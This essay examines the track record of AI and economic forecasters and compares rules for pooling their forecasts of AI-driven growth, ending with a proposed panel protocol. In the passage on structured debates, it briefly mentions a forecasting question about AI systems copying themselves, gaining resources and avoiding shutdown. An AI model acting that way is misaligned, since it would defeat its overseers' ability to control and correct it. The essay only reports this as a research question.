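One of the best records so far belongs to a pool that was not diverse. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

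| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
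| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some members of this group answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, which made the forecast easier. The group expected 40% by the end of 2025. Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who came from many more fields, answered months later and still expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. On this question, the pool from one well-informed community was clearly more accurate than the broader one.

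The same people did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the revenue the companies earned and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for these effects. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but correcting it removes only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold.

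Expecting very fast long-term progress didn't make people more accurate. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. Belonging to a community that follows AI closely does seem to have helped with forecasts a year ahead.

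### Should outsiders defer to the AI community?

*The AI people have been right a lot*, by Dylan Matthews, makes the case for trusting this community more. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them were worried about powerful AI, and he wrote an article arguing that a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from global poverty. He now considers that a serious mistake. The people at the conference had been open to the idea that AI might soon change the world, while most computer scientists, businesses and financial institutions had not prepared for it.

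Matthews also points to more specific forecasts. At the end of 2024, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, although they, too, underestimated revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, companies were on course to invest $650 billion to $700 billion that year.

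Hindsight makes this argument look better than it is. People remember the AI community of 2015 because AI became important, but they have mostly forgotten the communities whose predictions failed. Matthews mentions one of these, the Extropians, technology enthusiasts best known in the 1990s, whose forecasts were often badly wrong. A fair test would list all the small groups that expected a technology to transform the world and count how many were right.

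Choosing individual winners raises the same problem. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th out of 421. If someone had named those two in advance, the chance that both would reach the top 14 by luck would be about one in a thousand. But if 20 well-known people took part and a writer mentioned whichever did well, the chance that at least two would reach the top 14 by luck would be about one in seven. Wildeford was a regular top forecaster before the survey, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

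Matthews, who now works for a foundation that has funded work on AI risk, calls the rule of trusting this community blunt and accepts that its members disagree widely. Matthews still views a forecast of 30% growth a year with "extreme skepticism", but would have dismissed it outright in 2015. That seems a reasonable use of the community's record, which is a reason to give high forecasts more than a negligible probability but provides little evidence about how an economy responds to AI.

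### From revenue to growth

Forecasters can be very wrong about AI revenue and still be right about GDP. The AI Digest forecast for the end of 2025 was too low by $14.4 billion, which is nearly half of the actual revenue but only 0.05% of a $30 trillion economy. Even the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. AI may be worth more to its users than they pay for it, but nobody has scored forecasts of that extra value.

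The closest an expert panel has come to a scored economic question is one about the share of work tasks done with AI. Most forecasters expected 4%, and the answer was 5.7%. Adoption is one of the three factors that Korinek multiplies to get from AI to growth. If a forecaster underestimated adoption by the same proportion and got the other two factors right, a forecast of 0.5 points of excess growth should have been 0.7. That error matters, but it is far too small to close the gap between an economist's forecast and an AI insider's.

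People who expected AI to affect GDP slowly have been right so far. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and reported in October 2026 that it had had none. The people who expected too little of AI were still roughly right about the economy in the short term. Most AI experts made the same forecast, so its accuracy doesn't show which community understands growth better.

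More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, including ones on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services.

### How forecasters handled the 1990s productivity boom

The last time a new technology noticeably raised US productivity growth, professional forecasters were slow to recognise it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites a 2000 estimate by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that associates computers and the internet with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in TFP growth in the late 1990s. From 1996 to 1999, professional forecasters typically expected the US economy to grow by 2% to 3% in the following year, but it grew by roughly 4% or more each time. Most of the forecasts were too low, so averaging them could do little to improve accuracy.

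Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was among those who noticed early that productivity growth had picked up. In 1996 he argued that productivity must be rising faster than official figures showed, since companies were reporting healthy profits without raising prices. Many of the Fed's own economists doubted this. His success gives some support for including people who use different information, such as what businesses report, but it is a single famous case.

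Forecasters underestimated the productivity boom when it began, then overestimated how long it would last. They raised their long-run projections in the early 2000s, but productivity growth slowed again from about 2005. If AI follows the same course, economists' pooled forecasts would be too low at first and too high later, so their accuracy in the first few years would be a poor guide to their accuracy over the next ten.

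One economist in the 2026 survey compared slow AI progress with the internet boom and forecast TFP growth of 1.8%, which they expected to fade. The median economist expected 1.2% a year for 2025–2029 overall, 1.0% if AI progress is slow and 2.0% if it is rapid. These medians imply that rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, would add one percentage point to annual growth compared with slow progress, less than twice as much as computers and the internet added.

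### What the growth figures show so far

US GDP grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to a summary of the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). That is close to the 2.5% a year that every expert group in the survey expected for 2025–2029. But the groups answered between October 2025 and February 2026, when most or all of 2025 was over, so the match doesn't show that they forecast well. Growth from 2026 to 2029 would have to average about 2.5% to match their forecast, and 3.5% to reach the five-year average of 3.3% that economists expect under rapid progress.

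The productivity figures don't show which forecasts are more accurate either. The Federal Reserve staff paper described earlier found a recent pickup in productivity, but attributed it to causes that predate generative AI.

Growth figures will take a long time to settle the smaller disagreements. Suppose that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for reasons unrelated to AI. An average over n years then has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n. For an AI effect of d points to be twice as large as that, the number of years has to be

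n = (2 × 1.5 / d)²

An effect of half a point would take 36 years to detect this way, an effect of one point would take nine years, and an effect of three points would take one year. So the figures can't yet show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Goldman Sachs's is more accurate, but they are evidence against any forecast that AI would add several points as early as 2025.

### How close is AI to the survey's 2030 scenarios?

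AI in December 2026 already matches much of the survey's slow scenario for the end of 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 39% chance on average. The table uses the descriptions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Almost all five-day freelance jobs | Often completes tasks of a day or more |
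| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Beyond the slow scenario in mathematics |
| Housework | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Well short of moderate |
| Driving | | Robotaxis go anywhere that people can drive | Robotaxis serve selected areas |

In software, AI has reached or nearly reached the slow scenario four years early, though there is some doubt because the survey also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. The moderate scenario is still some way off. In April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The scenario's five working days are 40 hours, or 3.7 doublings more. If task length doubles every seven months, as METR found in 2025 for tasks that AI completes half the time, AI would complete 40-hour tasks 80% of the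 time by around the middle of 2028. "Almost all" jobs is a higher standard than 80%, but AI would still have more than two years to meet it before the scenario's deadline.

AI is further ahead in mathematics, where Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. That looks more like the rapid scenario, in which AI shortens years of research to months or days. Robots are the furthest behind, as the survey respondents who departed from the scenarios had expected.

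Respondents had to judge which scenario would fit best overall, so nobody can score their odds until 2030. However, the slow scenario will fit best only if progress in cognitive work stalls soon or robotics counts heavily in the overall judgment, so the economists' 39% for that scenario now looks too high.

Correcting it would hardly change the economists' growth forecast. If we move all of that 39% to the moderate scenario and use their own median forecasts for each scenario, expected growth in 2025–2029 rises from 2.5% to 2.7%. Economists can therefore be badly wrong about AI and still be nearly right about growth, if they are right about how the economy absorbs AI. No group has a record of forecasting that absorption yet.

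## How should forecasts from several communities be combined?

Suppose a panel has forty economists who each expect growth of 2% a year and ten engineers who each expect 6%. The median forecast is 2% and the average over all fifty people is 2.8%. Averaging each community first and then averaging the two results gives 4%, so the choice of rule alone changes the combined forecast by up to two percentage points.

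### Averages and medians

The median protects a pool from extreme errors, such as 300% typed in place of 3%. Using it assumes that forecasts far from the middle are mostly mistakes, so it loses information when a minority is right. In this panel, the engineers could forecast 6% or 60% growth without changing the result. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compared several rules on twelve sets of judgments, on subjects from the calories in a meal to the winners of basketball games. The median had a larger error than the plain average in ten of them.

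An average over people weights each community by its headcount, which often depends mainly on who answered the invitation. In the three-part error formula, this panel's average over people has an error variance of S + 0.68C + 0.02I. Averaging within each community first, and then across the two, gives S + 0.5C + 0.031I. The C term shrinks because the communities count equally, but the I term grows because ten engineers get half the total weight. Averaging the communities first is therefore better if C is more than about a sixteenth of I. Rough estimates from the 2026 survey put C above that threshold, at about a sixth of I.

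Averaging by community has its own weaknesses. The organiser decides what counts as a community, and splitting the engineers into "researchers" and "programmers" would raise the pooled forecast from 4% to 4.7%. Equal weights also give a small community too much influence if people joined it because of what they already expected.

### Weights from past accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way of weighting experts by their records. It works roughly as follows.

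1. Experts answer the questions of interest and about ten test questions from their field, whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity they give a median, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.
2. The organisers calculate how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly on the test questions. For example, if four of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the chance is only about 1.3%.
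3. They also score how informative the answers are, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges.
4. Experts who score well on both counts get more weight when the organisers mix the forecasts.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reports on 49 studies with 530 experts. Only 26% of the experts passed the usual 5% test of calibration. Performance weights had the best combined score in 40 studies and equal weights in five, but this comparison favours performance weights because it used the same test questions to set the weights and score the results. Equal-weight mixtures passed the calibration test in 47 studies, one more than performance-weighted ones, but were about half as informative. The typical forecast missed the true value by 38% with performance weights and by 43% with equal weights.

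Suitable test questions for weighting forecasts of AI-driven growth are hard to find. If the test were ten questions about benchmark scores, people who follow AI closely would get the most weight in the growth forecast. But in the record so far, skill at forecasting what AI can do has been a weak predictor of skill at forecasting how an economy absorbs it. Questions about the share of firms using AI, or productivity in industries that adopted it early, would be more relevant to growth. Until enough of these have answers, equal weights seem safer.

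### Asking people what others will say

Some rules need no track record. They ask each person for a forecast and for a prediction of what everyone else will say.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes. They expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no, many of whom probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it. Over 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

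The same experiments show how shared knowledge can mislead a crowd. Art professionals judged whether paintings would sell for more than $30,000, and they all knew that expensive paintings are rare. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Everyone had allowed for the same fact, so the vote counted it once per person. Pooling forecasts from economists who all know that growth has been about 2% for 150 years may overcount that fact in the same way.

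Palley and Soll (2019) adapted the idea to numbers in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Let f be the average forecast and g the average prediction of other people's forecasts. Their simplest rule, the minimal pivot, is

estimate = f + (f − g)

Suppose everyone on a panel knows the history of growth, which points to 2%. Half of them also have private evidence about AI that points to 6% on average, and they give that evidence half the weight in their forecasts.

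| | Own forecast | Prediction of the others' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without private evidence | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| People with private evidence | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.25% |

People with private evidence predict that the panel will average 2.5%, because they expect half of it to say 2% and the other half to average 3%, which is between the history and their own view. The minimal pivot gives 3.75%. Someone who knew how many people had private evidence, and how much weight they gave it, could recover the full 6%, but organisers rarely know either. Rilling therefore proposes doubling the correction, to f + 2(f − g), which gives 4.5% here. In the model, with a large crowd, this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a greater expected squared error than the plain average. The doubled correction beat the average in all twelve of Rilling's datasets and did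 best of all the rules in eight. For grocery prices, it reduced the error by about an eighth.

All this assumes that people start from the same prior and differ only in their evidence. Suppose instead that nobody has private evidence. Half the panel are economists whose prior is 2%, and half are engineers whose prior is 6%, so the average forecast is 4%. If the economists have never heard the engineers' view, they expect everyone to say 2%. The engineers know both views and expect an average of 4%. Then g is 3%, the minimal pivot gives 5%, and Rilling's rule gives 6%, which is the engineers' prior. If instead the economists know both views and the engineers know only their own, the two rules give 3% and 2%. Both rules move the forecast towards the prior of whichever community knows more about the other, even though neither has any private evidence. For AI growth, it is therefore better to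 use people's predictions of others' answers to find out which communities know the others' arguments than to adjust the forecast.

### Pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1

A panel on AI growth also has to pool probabilities, such as the chance of rapid AI progress. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged probabilities are often too cautious.

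Averaging probability forecasts tends to give a result too close to 50%, for two reasons. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 90%, a person can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this. Second, people who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly keep their answers closer to 50%, which affects the median too. If many people say 60% and each has different evidence, someone who had seen all of it could be much more confident.

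Baron and colleagues correct for both effects with

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a sets the strength of the push. With a = 2.5, one of their examples, 60% becomes 73%. In their forecasting data, values of a above 1 improved accuracy, though they later found cases where the best value was below 1 because people had been overconfident.

How far a pooled forecast should move from the average toward 0 or 1 depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. If it lands heads, the chance that it has two heads is 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the right pooled forecast is still 2/3. If each saw a separate flip of that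 coin land heads, it is 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so choosing the right pooled forecast requires knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

If neither forecaster had seen a flip, and both just believed that two-thirds of the coins in the basket have two heads, they would again say 2/3. But they would have no separate evidence to add up, so a combined forecast of 4/5 would not be justified. The model in Satopää and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that all forecasters start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Economists and engineers don't fit that assumption, because much of their disagreement comes from different priors.

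*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures extremeness from the base rate that everyone knows, not from 50%, which can change the direction in which the average should be pushed. It rains in Phoenix on about one day in ten. If forecasters with separate evidence give an average of 30% for tomorrow, the evidence points to rain, and the pooled forecast should generally be above 30%. The formula with a = 2.5 lowers the average to 11%, almost back to the base rate. The paper also shows that when experts share evidence, the average should be pushed less, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

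Economists in the 2026 survey gave rapid AI progress an average chance of 14%. The same formula would lower this to 1%, almost removing the scenario that matters most for high growth. Rapid AI progress also has no agreed base rate, so we don't know whether 14% is high or low by the standard that Lichtendahl and colleagues use. For both reasons, it is better to leave the 14% average unadjusted.

### What happens to the tail

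In the earlier example, economists expect 2% and engineers expect 6%. We assume here that each forecast is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. There are two common ways to average the curves with equal weight for each community.

*Averaging quantiles* means averaging the growth rates at each probability. The economists see a 10% chance of growth above 3.3%, and the engineers see a 10% chance of growth above 7.3%, so the pooled forecast is a 10% chance of growth above 5.3%. *Mixing the distributions* means averaging the probabilities for each growth rate. The economists see almost no chance of growth above 6%, and the engineers see a 50% chance, so the pooled probability is 25%.

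| | Averaging quantiles | Mixing distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average growth | 4% | 4% |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Chance of growth below 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Chance of growth between 3% and 5% | 68% | 16% |
| Chance of growth above 6% | 2% | 25% |

Averaging quantiles gives most of the probability to a middle range that neither community considers likely. As Cooke shows, the variance of a mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of their means, which here is 1 + 4 = 5. The variance of a quantile average can't exceed the average of the individual variances, however far apart the forecasts are. If the engineers expected 20% instead of 6%, the quantile average would be centered on 11%, still with a standard deviation of 1, and would practically rule out both communities' forecasts.

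The evidence on calibration is mixed. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found that quantile averages did better than mixtures on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. This held both when the mixtures were too wide and when they were too narrow. But in the 49 studies that Cooke collected, quantile averages failed the calibration test in 28, severely in 15 of them, while equal-weight mixtures failed in two.

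*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) helps explain the conflict. Mixing forecasts tends to widen the range, which is useful when the individual ranges are too narrow but makes the result too wide when they are already right. The paper describes adjusted mixtures that can correct the width in either direction, but choosing the adjustment requires data on past outcomes.

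Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Professional forecasts of ordinary growth also tend to lie close together, so a quantile average loses little by ignoring the gaps between them. Forecasts of AI-driven growth can lie much further apart. In the 2026 survey, disagreement about growth within scenarios made up 31% of the variance in AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s. Averaging their quantiles would remove about that much of the variance, making the pool look more certain by leaving out its members' disagreement.

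Mixing seems the better choice for forecasts that rest on rival accounts of how AI affects an economy. If one account is right and we don't know which, the chance of very high growth is the average of the chances under each. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for single probabilities. If one expert says 1%, another says 10% and you can't tell whom to trust, the essay recommends 5.5% rather than the 3.2% given by the geometric mean of the odds.

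A mixture still depends on the weights. If each of the fifty people had equal weight, the pooled chance of growth above 6% would be 10% instead of 25%.

### Pooling by parts

A panel can divide the question between communities instead of averaging their whole forecasts. AI specialists estimate the probability of each scenario, economists forecast growth in each scenario, and the organisers combine the economists' distributions, weighting each by the probability the specialists gave its scenario. The earlier swap of probabilities between groups in the 2026 survey worked the same way.

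The two communities' forecasts can be meaningfully combined only if both mean the same thing by each scenario. Respondents to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* only had to judge which scenario fitted best on balance, so "rapid" could include a world where AI outperforms people at office work but robots lag behind.

Suppose an AI specialist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, made up of 35% for office work alone and 5% for office work and robots together. An economist expects growth of 2% without rapid progress, 3% if AI masters only office work, and 10% if it also has capable robots. The correct combination is

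0.60 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.75%

But if the economist thinks "rapid" always includes robots, the organisers will calculate

0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 10 = 5.2%

The pooled forecast nearly doubles because of one ambiguous word, although neither person has made a mistake about AI or the economy.

Adoption causes the same problem, because the survey's scenarios describe only what AI can do, while the top scenario from Korinek and colleagues also assumes widespread use. Multiplying that scenario's 15.4% growth by the survey's probability of rapid progress would implicitly assume that rapid progress always leads to widespread use.

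Organisers can reduce the danger by asking for three separate forecasts: the probability of stated capabilities, the probability of stated levels of adoption given those capabilities, and growth given both. They should also ask everyone for an unconditional forecast of growth. If a person's three answers are inconsistent with their unconditional forecast, the organisers can ask why before combining any forecasts.

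### Does discussion help?

Discussion can spread evidence that only a few people have, but it can also make people's errors more alike. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* notes that some researchers have found that communication makes crowds less accurate, presumably for this second reason.

Suppose five people forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, and after talking they all move halfway to the average. The average is still 4%, so it is no more accurate, but the forecasts now range only from 2.5% to 7%, which makes the pool look more certain. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, people repeatedly estimated facts. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group's estimate did not improve.

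In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that when everyone in a network had equal influence, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, because people who started closer to the truth tended to move less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good. A workshop on AI-driven growth that opens with a talk by a Nobel laureate or the head of an AI company resembles the centralised network.

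Anonymity doesn't stop forecasters from influencing each other. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see some of the others' answers and then answer again. Participants influenced each other considerably, even on purely logical questions. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had admitted to being undecided. AI-driven economic growth may well be a tricky question, and the best-known forecasters on it are rarely undecided.

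The Forecasting Research Institute's structured debates between people worried and unworried about AI are the closest precedent for a panel of rival communities. The 22 participants discussed the evidence and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Discussion may therefore not bring economists' and engineers' forecasts closer, but it can produce questions worth tracking and show whether the two groups mean the same thing by a scenario.

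### A protocol for a panel on AI growth

The following design would take about a day of each member's time at the start and an hour or two every six months.

1. **Ask about something that statisticians will measure.** The main question is average yearly growth of US GDP, as officially measured, in 2031–2035. Members also say how fast the economy would have grown without AI, which gives their excess growth, but the panel scores only the first figure.
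2. **Recruit five communities of about twelve people:** academic economists, embedded economists, AI researchers and engineers, superforecasters, and people who introduce AI in ordinary firms or build power stations and data centres. The embedded economists should come from at least four companies. The organisers record when each member joined an employer and whether they own shares in an AI company.
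3. **Define the scenarios by thresholds.** One threshold might be that AI completes 90% of five-day software jobs at no more than the human cost, and another that firms use AI for 40% of office work. Office work and robotics get separate thresholds.
4. **Collect private answers before any discussion.** Members divide 100% among growth below 0%, 0–2%, 2–3%, 3–5%, 5–10%, 10–20% and above 20%. This records their tails directly, so nobody has to guess them from a bell curve. They also give odds for the scenarios, growth in each scenario, and a prediction of every other community's average.
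5. **Share evidence, then discuss it in small mixed groups.** Embedded economists present whatever their companies will let them publish, and every member gets the same documents. Each group has one person from each community and no fixed leader. Members see each other's reasons before they see any numbers.
6. **Collect private answers again and keep both rounds.** If the forecasts converge, the organisers check whether members can name the evidence that moved them. If few can, the first round is the one to use.
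7. **Mix the distributions, within each community and then across the five, with equal weights.** The organisers don't push probabilities towards 0 or 1 and don't drop extreme forecasts. They separately calculate a forecast by parts, with scenario odds from the AI researchers and engineers and growth from both groups of economists, and investigate if it differs much from the main one.
8. **Publish the whole distribution,** with each community's forecast beside it and a version of the pool that leaves out the embedded economists. Readers can then see how much difference that community makes and apply their own discount for selection.
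9. **Score short-range questions every six months.** Some concern what AI can do and others concern adoption and productivity. Once at least ten questions of one kind have answers, the organisers can move the weights for that part of the forecast halfway from equal weights to performance weights. They keep following members who change jobs.

Treating embedded economists as a separate community adds little variance to the pooled forecast, even if the organisers misjudge them. Suppose economists, engineers and embedded economists each get a third of the weight. If the embedded economists' error is an even mix of the other two communities' errors, as in the earlier example, the variance from community errors is 0.5C, the same as without them. With an 80/20 mix it rises only to 0.52C, and an additional error specific to embedded economists, with a variance of 0.5, would add about 0.06. Including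 them also lets the panel hear their evidence and build up the first separate record of how well they forecast.
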